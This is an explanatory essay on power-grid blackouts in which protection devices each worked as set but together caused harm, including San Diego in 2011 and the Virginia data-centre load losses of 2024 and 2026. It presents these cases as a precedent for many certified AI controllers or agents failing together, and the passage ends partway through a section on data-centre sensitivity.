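# Protection system interaction failures on power grids as a precedent for many AI controllers acting together

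## What does it mean for automatic protection to be right device by device and wrong together?

An interaction failure is harm that results from the combined actions of devices or agents, each of which met its own specification. Power grids provide some well-documented cases. Many automatic devices protect a grid, and each one disconnects a line, a generator or a block of customers when its own measurements cross a limit. This usually keeps a problem small. In some serious blackouts, however, devices that acted exactly as engineers had set them disconnected equipment that the rest of the grid needed, and the disturbance spread. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now deploy many automatic decision-makers in shared systems, so the history of grid protection is a possible precedent for how those systems could fail.

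### How a grid responds when something disappears

A grid carries power from generators to customers over high-voltage transmission lines, which meet at substations. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that alternating current divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to the current. When a line switches off, its power moves at once to the remaining lines. Protective devices can therefore affect one another without any communication link, because when one device opens a line, the currents and voltages at other devices change.

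Supply also has to match demand from moment to moment. Any mismatch changes the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. Frequency falls if a generator drops out and rises if a large block of customers does. *Recent Blackouts in US and Continental Europe* (Bialek, 2004) gives an example from Sweden on 23 September 2003. At 12.30 pm a valve problem cut the Oskarshamn nuclear station's output by about 1,200 megawatts (MW). The drop in frequency triggered an automatic increase in generation in northern Sweden, Norway, Finland and eastern Denmark, and frequency settled slightly below 49.90 hertz, the lower limit for normal operation. Up to that point the system had coped as planned.

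Voltage depends more on local conditions, especially on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. Generators and capacitor banks supply it. Transmission lines also supply it when lightly loaded, but when heavily loaded they consume it, and it does not travel far. Losing a generator can therefore lower voltage, both because the area loses a source of reactive power and because the remaining lines carry more current and consume more of it. Losing a large load raises voltage because the lines, now lightly loaded, supply reactive power. Engineers often quote voltage per unit, as a fraction of its normal value, so 1.07 per unit is 7% high. Low voltage can damage motors and lead to voltage collapse, while high voltage can break down insulation and start an electric arc.

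Operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or generator, a rule called the N-1 criterion. After such a loss, the policy in force in 2003 gave them at most 30 minutes to prepare the grid for another. The rule does not remove the risk that a single loss will start a blackout. FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which writes North American reliability standards, traced the start of the 2011 San Diego blackout to the loss of one line (FERC and NERC, 2012).

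### Devices that act without an operator

A fault is a short circuit or similar abnormal condition on grid equipment, such as when a hot line sags into a tree. The fault draws a very large current and pulls the voltage down. A protection relay measures the grid and signals a switch called a circuit breaker to open when a measurement crosses a set threshold. This can take less than a tenth of a second.

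The most common type on transmission lines is the impedance relay. It divides the voltage V at its end of the line by the current I to get the apparent impedance:

Z = V / I

In a fault V falls and I climbs, so Z drops, and it drops furthest when the fault is close. The relay can thus use Z as a rough measure of distance, which engineers divide into three zones:

- Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line. The relay trips with no delay.
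- Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond. A short delay gives a relay closer to the fault time to act first.
- Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and waits one to two seconds. It is a backup, in case the equipment that should clear a distant fault does not work.

Engineers choose such thresholds and delays through a coordination study, so that devices act in the intended order. But heavy load can produce the same reading as a distant fault. If voltage sags to 0.9 per unit while current doubles, Z falls to 0.9/2, or 45% of its usual value, even though there is no short circuit.

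Most faults on the North American grid are temporary, so many lines also have automatic reclosing. The breaker opens, waits for up to about half a second while the air around the arc recovers, and closes again. Reclosing can do harm if the grid has changed in the meantime. During the 2003 blackout, a line in Michigan reclosed when the two sides of the breaker were 70 degrees out of phase, because it had no relay to check first that they matched. The Task Force found no evidence that this harmed the local generators, but it thought such a check worth studying.

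Load shedding disconnects some customers to keep the rest supplied. Under-voltage schemes disconnect several hundred megawatts of load in stages when local voltage stays below a set level, typically around 89 to 92% of normal, for some seconds. Under-frequency schemes respond to a shortage of generation. In North America in 2004, they generally started at 59.3 hertz and disconnected at least 25 to 30% of load in steps, with the last step just above 57.5 hertz, the frequency at which relays disconnect generators to prevent damage. The order matters because a generator that disconnects early worsens the shortage that load shedding is meant to correct.

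A remedial action scheme (RAS), also called a special protection system, automatically detects a condition that planners have studied in advance and takes a corrective step beyond isolating a fault, such as tripping generators. NERC's *RAS Definition Development* (2014) records the older official wording for these conditions, "abnormal or predetermined system conditions". One such scheme in New Brunswick was meant to cut generation if the main link to New England failed. In the 2003 blackout, a power surge and a rise in frequency triggered it, and it cut 380 MW of generation even though the link was intact.

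### Four kinds of event

Here, a protective device operates correctly if it meets its local specification. This means that it responds to the measurements it receives as its thresholds, delays and logic prescribe, and that its owner chose those settings deliberately and within the rules of the time. Operation that is correct in this sense may still be bad for the grid.

A misoperation is a protection device acting when its specification says it should not, or failing to act when it should. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) repeats the official definition, which is the "failure of a Composite Protection System to operate as intended for protection purposes". A composite protection system is all the protection for one piece of equipment, so if one of a transformer's relays does not operate during a fault but another clears it properly, no misoperation has occurred.

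*Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, the NERC reporting standard that took effect in April 2021, gives many such examples. In one, a generator's protection has too long a delay, so the backup relay on a neighbouring line trips. NERC assesses each protection system separately, and it counts a misoperation against the generator's protection but not the line's, because the line's relay had the right settings. The standard does not apply to remedial action schemes, generator controls or the electronic equipment that regulates voltage, so misoperation statistics leave out many of the automatic systems whose combined actions can cause failures.

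Even in an ordinary misoperation, the relay has often applied its settings correctly. *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021) analysed the cases that grid companies had reported to NERC and found that unnecessary trips far outnumbered failures to trip. Incorrect settings were the leading cause.

A wrong setting can sit unnoticed for years. In *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies by rational supervision* (1994), engineers at Virginia Polytechnic Institute named this kind of defect a hidden failure: a failed component, an inappropriate setting or a wrong connection that nobody detects until some other disturbance exposes it and a cascade begins. A later article from Virginia Polytechnic and Cornell, *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* (1996), cites a study of the significant disturbances that NERC reported for 1984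 to 1988. Relays played some part in 75% of the major ones, commonly because a nearby fault, an overload or a reversed power flow had exposed a defect. That figure is weak evidence of how often correct relays do harm, because it counts every kind of relay involvement.

An inspector who knew where to look could find a hidden failure in a device, and repairing that device would remove the failure. The same inspector would find nothing wrong with any device involved in an interaction failure.

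The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 involved both rule-breaking and relays that worked as set. It cut off an area of about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began with human and organisational failures. The Ohio utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and its operators did not know that their alarm system had stopped. Three 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and tripped, and their power shifted to other lines. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line, above its emergency rating and at depressed voltage, tripped on its zone 3 relay. There was no fault, but high current and low voltage together gave the same reading as a distant one. Over the next five minutes or so, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that their owners had set to reach as far, and their loss put more load on the remaining lines. The U.S.-Canada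 Power System Outage Task Force concluded that all of these relays operated according to their settings. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down. Many had settings that nobody had coordinated with the load-shedding schemes.

Sticht disagrees about the relays, and writes that trips like these would often be called misoperations. There is a case for that view, since the relays were meant to clear faults, there was no fault on Sammis-Star, and the Task Force itself wrote that zone 3 should not trip a line under typical emergency conditions. The two judgements differ because Sticht's is based on the relays' purpose and the other on their settings.

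For this question, it is better to judge a relay against its settings than against its purpose. A technician who tested the Sammis-Star relay on 13 August would have compared it with its settings and passed it. If purpose were the standard, almost any trip that hurt the grid would count as a misoperation in hindsight, and the definition would leave almost no interaction failures. The drawback of using settings is that a relay with a poorly chosen setting can count as correct. The definition of "correct" above limits this problem, since a setting that someone entered by mistake, or that broke a rule in force, is still a defect, but some cases will remain arguable.

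### From relays to learned controllers and AI agents

A learned controller acts by a rule it acquired through training on data or simulation, for example to adjust the voltage at a solar plant. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes sequences of actions towards a goal, such as writing and running software or placing orders with suppliers. Neither has a short list of thresholds that a technician could check. Developers instead test its behaviour and decide what counts as a pass. These tests define acceptable behaviour, as settings do for a relay, but less completely, because they sample only some of the situations that the controller or agent will meet. A defect outside the sample resembles a hidden failure. Component certification is approval based on tests of one device, model or agent alone. If every member of a group has honestly earned it, what does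 that imply about the group?

### A test for interaction failures

Three questions decide whether a disturbance belongs in this category, and they apply in the same form to relays, learned controllers and AI agents:

1. Did each part meet its specification?
2. Did the combination of their actions cause the harm?
3. Would changing one part's action have prevented it?

The last question draws on the definition of a cause in NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), which requires that something be necessary for the blackout and, together with the other causes, sufficient to produce it. A yes shows that the outcome depended on how one part's action combined with the others. A no is harder to interpret, because when a thousand identical devices trip together, changing one makes almost no difference even though the group caused the damage.

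A blackout in which every device worked correctly is not always a case of protection being wrong together, as the rest of the Swedish story shows. Five minutes after the loss at Oskarshamn, a damaged isolator, a type of switch, collapsed in the Horred substation. An arc joined two busbars, the heavy conductors to which the lines connect. Relays tripped everything on both busbars, as designed, disconnecting another 1,750 MW of nuclear generation and two lines between central and southern Sweden. The blackout affected about 5 million people. Bialek describes no fault in the relays, but this was an equipment failure, because the harm came from a broken mechanical joint and a short circuit would have remained on the grid if the relays had not tripped.

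The 2003 blackout in North America fits this description only in part. The line relays met their specifications, but FirstEnergy and several other organisations broke operating rules. NERC therefore listed the causes as FirstEnergy's lack of awareness of conditions on its system, tree growth near its lines and weak support from the regional coordinators, and put the zone 3 relays among "other deficiencies". It looked for causes only in the period before the Sammis-Star line tripped, because it judged that the installed protection could hardly have stopped the cascade after that.

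The relays mattered much more to the spread of the blackout than to its start. The Task Force estimated that without the fast trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. One smaller line in Ohio had lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. Even a 15-minute delay might have given operators time to recognise the problem and disconnect some customers. This is a judgement about what was possible, since no model can determine the exact delay. It supports calling the spread an interaction failure and the start a failure to follow the rules.

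## How did protection schemes that worked as designed help black out San Diego in 2011?

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, about 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and the Mexican state of Baja California lost power within 11 minutes of a single transmission line tripping. As in 2003, planners and operators had made serious mistakes beforehand. In 2011, however, two remedial action schemes had a large effect on who lost power. Both worked as their owners had set them to, but nobody had studied their effects on the wider grid. FERC and NERC opened a joint inquiry the next day. Their staff reconstructed the event in a computer model, then reran it with individual schemes behaving differently, so there is better evidence than usual about which actions mattered.

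### Three routes into San Diego

Power reached the San Diego area by three parallel routes. Arizona Public Service operated the eastern route, a 500-kilovolt (kV) line between the Hassayampa and North Gila substations. The northern route was Path 44, a group of five 230-kV lines that started at the San Onofre nuclear station. The third route ran between these two, through the lower-voltage networks of smaller utilities, chiefly the Imperial Irrigation District (IID).

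The day was hot, and demand in IID's area was close to its summer peak. Some generators had already shut down for autumn maintenance, including more than 600 MW in Baja California. The main routes still seemed to have spare capacity, with the 500-kV line at 78% of its limit and Path 44 at 59%.

A technician at North Gila was disconnecting a capacitor bank from the 500-kV line when he lost his place in the written instructions and skipped the step that would have diverted the current around the bank. When he opened the next switch, an arc formed and grew until it connected two of the line's three conductors. Relays detected the fault and correctly tripped the line in 43 milliseconds. The same line had tripped several times before, most recently in July, without causing a wider outage.

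### Eleven minutes

A protection scheme at San Onofre would open all five lines of Path 44, San Diego's northern supply, if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. The combined current at each stage therefore shows how close San Diego was to losing that supply.

| Time | Event | Path 44 current afterwards (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | 500-kV line trips | 5,900 |
| 15:27:49 | A generator in Baja California trips | 6,200 |
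| 15:28:16 | Two IID transformers at Coachella Valley trip | 6,600 |
| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer trips | up to 7,800, then about 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 | Two transformers at Gila, near Yuma, trip | 7,400 |
| 15:36:40 to 15:37:41 | More transformers and a power plant near Yuma trip | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | A line into IID's southern network trips | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | The S Line scheme trips generators in Baja California | 9,500 |
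| 15:38:02 | The S Line scheme opens the S Line | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme opens Path 44 | 0 |

The cascade began at Coachella Valley, where two transformers linked IID's 230-kV and 92-kV networks. Losing the 500-kV line pushed them to 130% of their normal rating. IID had cautiously set their overload relays to trip at about 127% because the transformers were rare and expensive. The relays disconnected both within 40 seconds. A NERC standard called for a setting of at least 150%, but it did not cover these transformers because one side ran below 100 kV. At 150%, the relays would not have tripped at that load, and IID's operators might have had time to act.

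IID had meant the relay on the Ramon transformer to trip at 120% of the normal rating, but it was mistakenly set to 207%. The mistake helped the grid by delaying Ramon's trip by about four minutes. At the intended setting, Ramon would have tripped almost as soon as the Coachella Valley pair did. IID corrected the setting after the blackout, and the inquiry concluded that the correction had raised the risk of another cascade.

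When Ramon tripped, voltage collapsed in IID's northern network and 444 MW of load disconnected in about a minute and a half. More equipment to the south and east then overloaded. At 15:37:55 a zone 3 relay tripped the line between El Centro and Pilot Knob. This left IID's southern network with only one source, a 230-kV connection to San Diego's system called the S Line.

### The S Line scheme

The S Line runs from IID's El Centro substation to the Imperial Valley substation, which IID owns jointly with San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E). IID chose the settings for the line's remedial action scheme, and SDG&E installed them at Imperial Valley. At the time of the blackout, the scheme was meant to protect one transformer at El Centro from overload.

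The scheme measured the power flowing along the S Line towards IID. If the flow exceeded 269 MW, it tripped generators at La Rosita in Baja California that fed the Imperial Valley substation, and if the flow exceeded 289 MW, it opened the S Line. On 8 September it disconnected 432 MW of generation and opened the S Line about four seconds later.

The inquiry found that the scheme "operated as designed", yet the transformer it was protecting was carrying only 38% of its normal rating, and that transformer's own overload relay would not have tripped below 178%. The scheme used flow on the S Line as an indicator of stress on the transformer. By 2011 this was a poor indicator, because IID had added another transformer at El Centro since the scheme was installed, which gave power from the S Line a second path into the local network.

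San Diego was relying on the same generators in Baja California. When they tripped, it drew the missing power through Path 44, raising the current there from 8,400 to 9,500 amps. Opening the S Line then removed IID's demand, but the current was still too high.

SDG&E had done some studies to check that the scheme worked with its own protection, but IID had done none to coordinate the scheme with the overload relays on its transformers. The two companies had not established how tripping the generators would affect Path 44 or the scheme at San Onofre.

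### The San Onofre scheme

Southern California Edison's separation scheme at San Onofre was designed to cut SDG&E off from Edison's grid as a last resort, in severe events outside normal planning. It measured the combined current in the five lines of Path 44. On 8 September the current stayed above 8,000 amps for about 26 seconds before the scheme opened all five lines at once. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) with Edison confirms that the scheme did this "as it was designed to do". The current had never crossed the threshold before, and Edison had never studied how the scheme would affect reliability.

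The separation also shut down both nuclear units. They stayed connected to Edison's side, but the sudden change in load made their turbines speed up. Controls designed to prevent overspeed tripped both units about six seconds later. Edison, which owned 78% of the station, had not coordinated the separation scheme with these controls.

The loss of the San Onofre nuclear units did not cause San Diego's blackout, because by then they were no longer connected to the city. It helped the rest of the western grid, which had too much generation after just losing 3,400 MW of demand. Losing 2,300 MW from San Onofre cut that surplus to 1,100 MW. However, Edison then took 87 hours to restore its lost generation.

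### Why load shedding did not save San Diego

San Diego, Baja California and the area around Yuma, Arizona, were now an island, a section of grid with no connection to the rest. They had far too little generation, so frequency fell quickly. Under-frequency load shedding began in less than a second. SDG&E's scheme disconnected up to 75% of the company's load within 1.3 seconds.

In Baja California, the Mexican utility CFE shed 512 MW of load, but about 590 MW of its generation tripped at almost the same time, so CFE drew more power from San Diego. Frequency briefly stopped falling at about 57.2 hertz, but three generators in SDG&E's area had relays set to disconnect them at 57.3 hertz. After these early losses, frequency dropped below 57 hertz, where most of the other generators would trip, and by 15:38:38 the whole island had blacked out.

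Some equipment did not work correctly in these last 17 seconds. The inquiry blamed the collapse partly on misoperations in CFE's load shedding and on the early generator trips. A bad fuse connection also disabled one of the relays meant to separate CFE from SDG&E. The end of the event therefore involved both misoperation and poor coordination between load shedding and generator protection.

The collapse was also hard to predict. After the blackout, SDG&E simulated the island and found that load shedding should have saved it. The standard regional models left out the generator trips, and the inquiry could reproduce the collapse only after adding details from the real event. A study done before 2011 with the same models could well have concluded that San Diego would survive the separation.

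### What the simulations found

The inquiry's most useful results come from changing what one scheme did and leaving the rest of the event alone:

- If the S Line scheme had opened the line but left the generators running, the current on Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 amps. The San Onofre scheme would probably not have operated. IID would still have lost power, but San Diego would probably have kept it.
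- If the S Line scheme had tripped only the generators, or had not acted at all, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amps. The San Onofre scheme would still have cut off San Diego.
- If the San Onofre scheme had not operated, San Diego and Baja California would have kept their power, with minor overloads near San Onofre. The inquiry gave conflicting answers about whether Yuma would also have survived.

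The S Line scheme played a smaller role than the table might suggest, because the current was already at 8,400 amps before it acted. San Diego would still have blacked out without the scheme. Its two-step design did harm because it tripped the generators before opening the line, which cancelled the relief that opening the line would have given Path 44.

The first result also depends on a narrow margin, since 7,730 amps is only 3.4% below the threshold. The inquiry generally aimed for its model to match measurements at important points to within 5% or 10 megavolt-amperes. The model did better than that on Path 44, with an error of about 1% at the two moments the inquiry tabulated, both early in the event. The inquiry varied in its confidence, writing in one place that the San Onofre scheme "might not" have operated and in another that it would not have.

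The third result is stronger because it does not depend on a current staying just below a threshold. Without the San Onofre scheme, San Diego would have stayed connected to the rest of the western grid. The scheme was meant to limit the damage from a severe disturbance, but it completed the San Diego blackout by cutting that connection.

### Why neither scheme had a proper review

Both schemes met NERC's definition of a special protection system, but the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which oversaw reliability in the region, used a narrower definition. WECC divided such schemes into four classes and counted only some of these classes as remedial action schemes. It excluded "Safety Nets", such as the San Onofre scheme, and "Local Area Protection Schemes", such as the S Line scheme.

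Edison believed that the Safety Net label excused it from studying the San Onofre scheme, and it did not submit the scheme to WECC's review committee. But WECC's guideline made a Safety Net subject to review if its unintended operation could cause a cascade. An owner could not know whether that condition applied without doing much of the study that the label seemed to make unnecessary.

The inquiry did that study afterwards. It simulated the San Onofre scheme operating by accident with no other equipment out of service, and found that if San Diego's load was above about 3,500 MW, voltage could collapse and black out the city and Baja California. Load had exceeded that level for 851 hours in 2010, about 10% of the year. The inquiry recommended that Edison and the California Independent System Operator (ISO), which ran most of the state's high-voltage grid, check this risk promptly and consider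 switching the scheme off in the meantime. It did not expect switching the scheme off to make the grid less reliable.

The S Line scheme's problem, by contrast, was its age. It was originally meant to protect the only 230/161-kV transformer at El Centro from overload as new power plants connected at Imperial Valley, and to protect IID if two pieces of equipment failed together at SDG&E's Miguel substation. IID's extra transformer dealt with the first concern, and changes at Miguel dealt with the second. The inquiry questioned whether the scheme was still needed. But Local Area Protection Schemes had no periodic review, so IID and SDG&E were not required to reassess it.

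A technician testing the device would not find this kind of defect. The S Line scheme still measured the power correctly and tripped at the right values, but the grid around it had changed. Only comparing the scheme with the changed grid could have revealed the problem. WECC brought both classes into its definition on 1 October 2011, three weeks after the blackout, and the rules now in force require periodic review of such schemes.

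### Planning and awareness

The inquiry mainly blamed weak operations planning and poor awareness of real-time conditions, which left operators failing to meet the N-1 criterion. It listed the failure to study protection systems among the other contributing factors. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* notes that eight of the inquiry's 27 recommendations came under the heading of protection systems.

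Plenty of evidence supported that ranking. Between April and October 2011, IID ran its next-day study no more than twice a week on average and reused old results on other days. For 8 September it relied on a summer model with over 1,000 MW more generation in the area than was available. The study did not show that losing the 500-kV line would trip the Coachella Valley transformers.

IID also missed a warning 44 minutes before the line tripped, when its software calculated that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other beyond its trip point. The software had no audible alarm, and the operator was not looking at the right screen. In any case, IID planned to start extra turbines only after losing the first transformer. The turbines took about 10 minutes to reach full power, but the relays tripped both transformers in less than 40 seconds.

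Operators elsewhere had similar trouble. Arizona Public Service told its neighbours that the 500-kV line would be back within minutes, but the line's two ends were about 72 degrees out of phase, and a relay would block reclosing above 60 degrees. The California ISO saw that Path 44 was over its normal limit, but it thought it had 30 minutes to correct this and ordered up power plants that needed 10 or 20 minutes to start. It had no alarm for the San Onofre scheme's 8,000-amp threshold. SDG&E estimated that it could have disconnected 240 MW of customers in about two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to.

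Better planning could have stopped the cascade before either scheme operated. In one simulation, the inquiry shifted 600 MW of generation from Arizona to Imperial Valley. Losing the 500-kV line then loaded the Coachella Valley transformers to only 111% of their normal rating, well below their trip setting. The Baja California plant that was shut for maintenance connected at Imperial Valley and could generate about 600 MW.

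The later penalties were also larger for operations than for the separation scheme. FERC (2015) approved a $16 million penalty for WECC, which had been the region's reliability coordinator. IID agreed to pay $12 million, and FindKnowDo's *FERC Approves Settlement in 2011 Southwest Blackout Case* lists violations of 10 requirements in standards on transmission operations and planning. Edison's penalty was $650,000. These sums are only a rough guide to responsibility, since Edison's, for example, took into account its cooperation and compliance programme.

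Still, poor planning and interacting devices are not as separate as the ranking implies, because some of the planning failures were failures to study interactions. The operating limits for the 500-kV line and Path 44 were wrong partly because planners had left the protection schemes out of their calculations, so operators could stay within those limits and still be one failure away from a cascade. IID had predicted in its next-day plan that if both Coachella Valley transformers tripped, Ramon would follow, and the S Line scheme would then trip generation. But IID had not connected this part of the sequence to the loss of the 500-kV line in Arizona, and nobody had followed the sequence as far as San Onofre.

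### Was it an interaction failure?

Most of the important devices, including the Coachella Valley relays, the S Line scheme and the turbine controls at San Onofre, behaved as their owners intended. The setting at Ramon was wrong, but the error delayed the cascade. The simulations show that changing one action, either at the S Line or at San Onofre, would probably have kept San Diego supplied. The spread of the blackout to San Diego therefore counts as an interaction failure, though the grid was already insecure when the event began, largely because of poor planning and operation.

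The San Onofre scheme is the hardest part to classify. In the 2014 settlement, FERC enforcement staff and NERC determined that Edison had broken a reliability standard by not coordinating the scheme with the turbine controls or with SDG&E's load shedding. Edison neither admitted nor denied this. If they were right, Edison did not fully follow the rules of the time when it chose the settings, so the scheme was not "correct" in the strict sense. But the alleged breach concerned the scheme's coordination with other equipment, and a test of the scheme alone would have shown it opening five lines at the current Edison had chosen.

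## Why do thousands of similar devices disconnect at once?

In San Diego in 2011, a few large protection schemes with different settings acted one after another. A grid can also lose a lot of generation or load when many smaller devices with similar settings measure the same disturbance and act together. This common response has affected solar plants in California, small generators in Great Britain and, more recently, the data centres of northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the world. The Virginia events of July 2024 and July 2026 caused no blackout, so they were closer to near misses than disasters, but the second was more than twice the size of the first.

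### Why similarity matters

Suppose a region has 100 data centres that each use 15 MW, and each one disconnects in 10% of grid disturbances. The average loss is then 150 MW per disturbance. If the sites respond independently, the grid loses more than 300 MW in fewer than one disturbance in 1,000. If the sites have identical settings and measure identical voltages, they all disconnect in the same 10% of disturbances, and the grid loses 1,500 MW each time, although the average is still 150 MW.

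A technician who tested a single data centre would find the same 10% in both cases. The danger comes from the correlation between sites, which a test of one site can't measure. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents built on the same model.

Real sites fall somewhere between these extremes. Their equipment varies, and a fault lowers voltage most at the sites closest to it. But data centres cluster, so one dip reaches many of them, and their owners reuse designs. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in a personal capacity in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the industry copied reference designs from campus to campus, and that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". This is an insider's judgement, as Savalia gives no figures for how many sites share a design.

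### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kV line in northern Virginia. This caused a permanent fault, which was still there each time automatic reclosing reconnected the line. The first of three attempts closed both ends of the line together, and the other two closed the ends separately, about five seconds apart.

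The relays cleared the fault properly each time, in 42 to 66 milliseconds. Nearby customers therefore had six short voltage dips, each down to between 0.25 and 0.40 per unit. The times below come from NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The last column shows the number of dips in the previous minute, including the latest.

| Dip | Cause | Seconds after first dip | Dips in the past minute |
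|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrester fails | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | First reclosing attempt, both ends | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Second attempt, end A | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | Second attempt, end B | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | Third attempt, end A | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | Third attempt, end B | 81.7 | 2 |

Data centres protect their computers from such dips with uninterruptible power supplies. In the most common designs, a battery takes over at once, and the load returns to the grid when grid voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. Another design uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff typically have to transfer the load back by hand.

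Some data centres also counted dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, the site switched to backup power and stayed there until someone reconnected it. This makes sense for a single site, since repeated dips suggest an unreliable supply and the batteries cannot carry the load for long.

At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at once and stayed off for hours. The total reduction was about 1,500 MW, all of it data centre load that the customers' own equipment disconnected. NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the counting logic.

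The effects on the grid were mild. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 1.07 per unit, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC was more worried about what would happen as data centres grew, because planners had long prepared for sudden losses of generation but not for losses of load on this scale.

This event fits the definition of an interaction failure, except that the harm was small. The relays, the reclosing and the counting logic all worked as their owners had set them to, and together they caused a loss that none of them would have caused alone. Changing the settings at one data centre would have made almost no difference, as is usual in a common response.

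Delaying the second reclosing attempts by 45 seconds might have made a large difference. With the other gaps unchanged, no minute would have contained three dips, so a counter with the typical setting would not have acted. But the margin would have been only 0.4 seconds, and not every site used that setting. Raising the counter's threshold from three dips to four would not have helped, because the fourth dip came within 22 seconds of the first. Finding the problem required comparing the reclosing timings with the counter timings.

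### Two waves in July 2026

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, another 230-kV line in northern Virginia failed. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presented findings from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, and preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion Energy. One of the line's conductors had pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had overheated the sleeve. Relays cleared the fault in two to three cycles, or at most 50 milliseconds, and the reclosing worked as designed. Dominion logged six faults on the line in about 81 seconds, almost the same pattern as in 2024.

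Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW at 07:56:33 and another of 1,099 MW at 07:57:40. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, the first loss raised the voltage, and a second group of data centres switched to backup power because of the high voltage. If this explanation is right, many sites disconnected in response to the same voltage dips, and their disconnection then raised the voltage past a different limit at other sites.

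The published figures do not fully agree. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but total load fell by only 3,869 MW in Dominion's zone and 3,779 MW across PJM. Some load may have returned between the waves, or demand elsewhere may have risen. Wharton does not reconcile the numbers. In November, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) gave the total as nearly 3.9 gigawatts (3,900 MW), which matches the fall in Dominion's zone.

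The timing is also uncertain. PJM recorded its lowest load at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion recorded the second loss. Both records can be right only if a similar amount of load came back in between. The last two reclosing attempts came at 07:57:25 and 07:57:30, shortly before the second loss, so new dips may have contributed to it. High voltage is a plausible but preliminary explanation for the second loss.

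It is also unclear how much dip counting mattered in 2026. The first loss came a few seconds after the third and fourth faults, which would fit dip counting. But Wharton attributes the transfer only to "voltage ride-through performance", meaning how well the sites stayed connected during the disturbance, and does not mention counters. The load also returned within 30 minutes this time, not after hours.

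PJM lost 3.8% of its load, and frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, under the 30 minutes the rules allow. In August, PJM said that the grid had not experienced significant reliability impacts, but in November it said that such events had posed serious threats.

Dominion's zone also lost about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) cites 25 losses of 100 to 400 MW each at cryptocurrency mines between late 2023 and early 2025. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

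### Solar inverters and small generators

Similar devices responding in the same way is an older problem among generators. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a series of faults on high-voltage lines. After one of them, solar plants stopped delivering nearly 1,200 MW, even though relays had cleared the fault normally.

NERC's 2017 report on the event found two main reasons. About 700 MW tripped because inverters, the electronics that convert the panels' direct current into alternating current, miscalculated the grid's frequency. The fault briefly distorted the voltage waveform, so the inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz and tripped immediately, although the actual frequency stayed above 59.8 hertz. About 450 MW more stopped because manufacturers had programmed inverters to pause whenever voltage left a normal range, whose lower limit was about 90%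 of nominal voltage.

The devices that paused were clearly acting as designed. This is more debatable for the frequency trips, because the inverters applied their thresholds correctly, but to false readings they had produced themselves.

Great Britain had a more harmful case on 9 August 2019, after lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Relays cleared the fault, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW and a gas plant at Little Barford lost 244 MW. According to the system operator's report, about 500 MW of small generation also disconnected. After frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers.

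The small generators had relays meant to disconnect them if their local network became separated from the main grid. Some of these relays detect a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave. The lightning strike caused such a shift, and they disconnected about 150 MW. Others detect a rapid change in frequency, with thresholds as low as 0.125 hertz per second, and they disconnected about 350 MW as frequency fell. As with the zone 3 relays in 2003, the measurements were real but had a different cause from the one the designers had in mind.

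Without the small generators, the initial loss would have been about 980 MW, just within the operator's reserve of roughly 1,000 MW. Load shedding might still have been necessary, because two more turbines at Little Barford tripped soon afterwards. Hornsea's control system had also become unstable, so the event was only partly a case of correctly working devices acting together. But it showed that generators too small to matter individually could use up half of a national reserve by disconnecting at once. Britain has since changed the frequency relays' threshold to 1 hertz per second, sustained for half a second.

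### Were the data centres too sensitive?

PJM and Savalia draw different conclusions from the Virginia events. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said after the 2026 event that relays had cleared the fault normally and that data centres should have stayed connected. He called the data centres "too sensitive" to voltage and compared them with wind and solar plants, whose inverters had also disconnected during minor disturbances. According to PJM Inside Lines, PJM and its stakeholders adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019.

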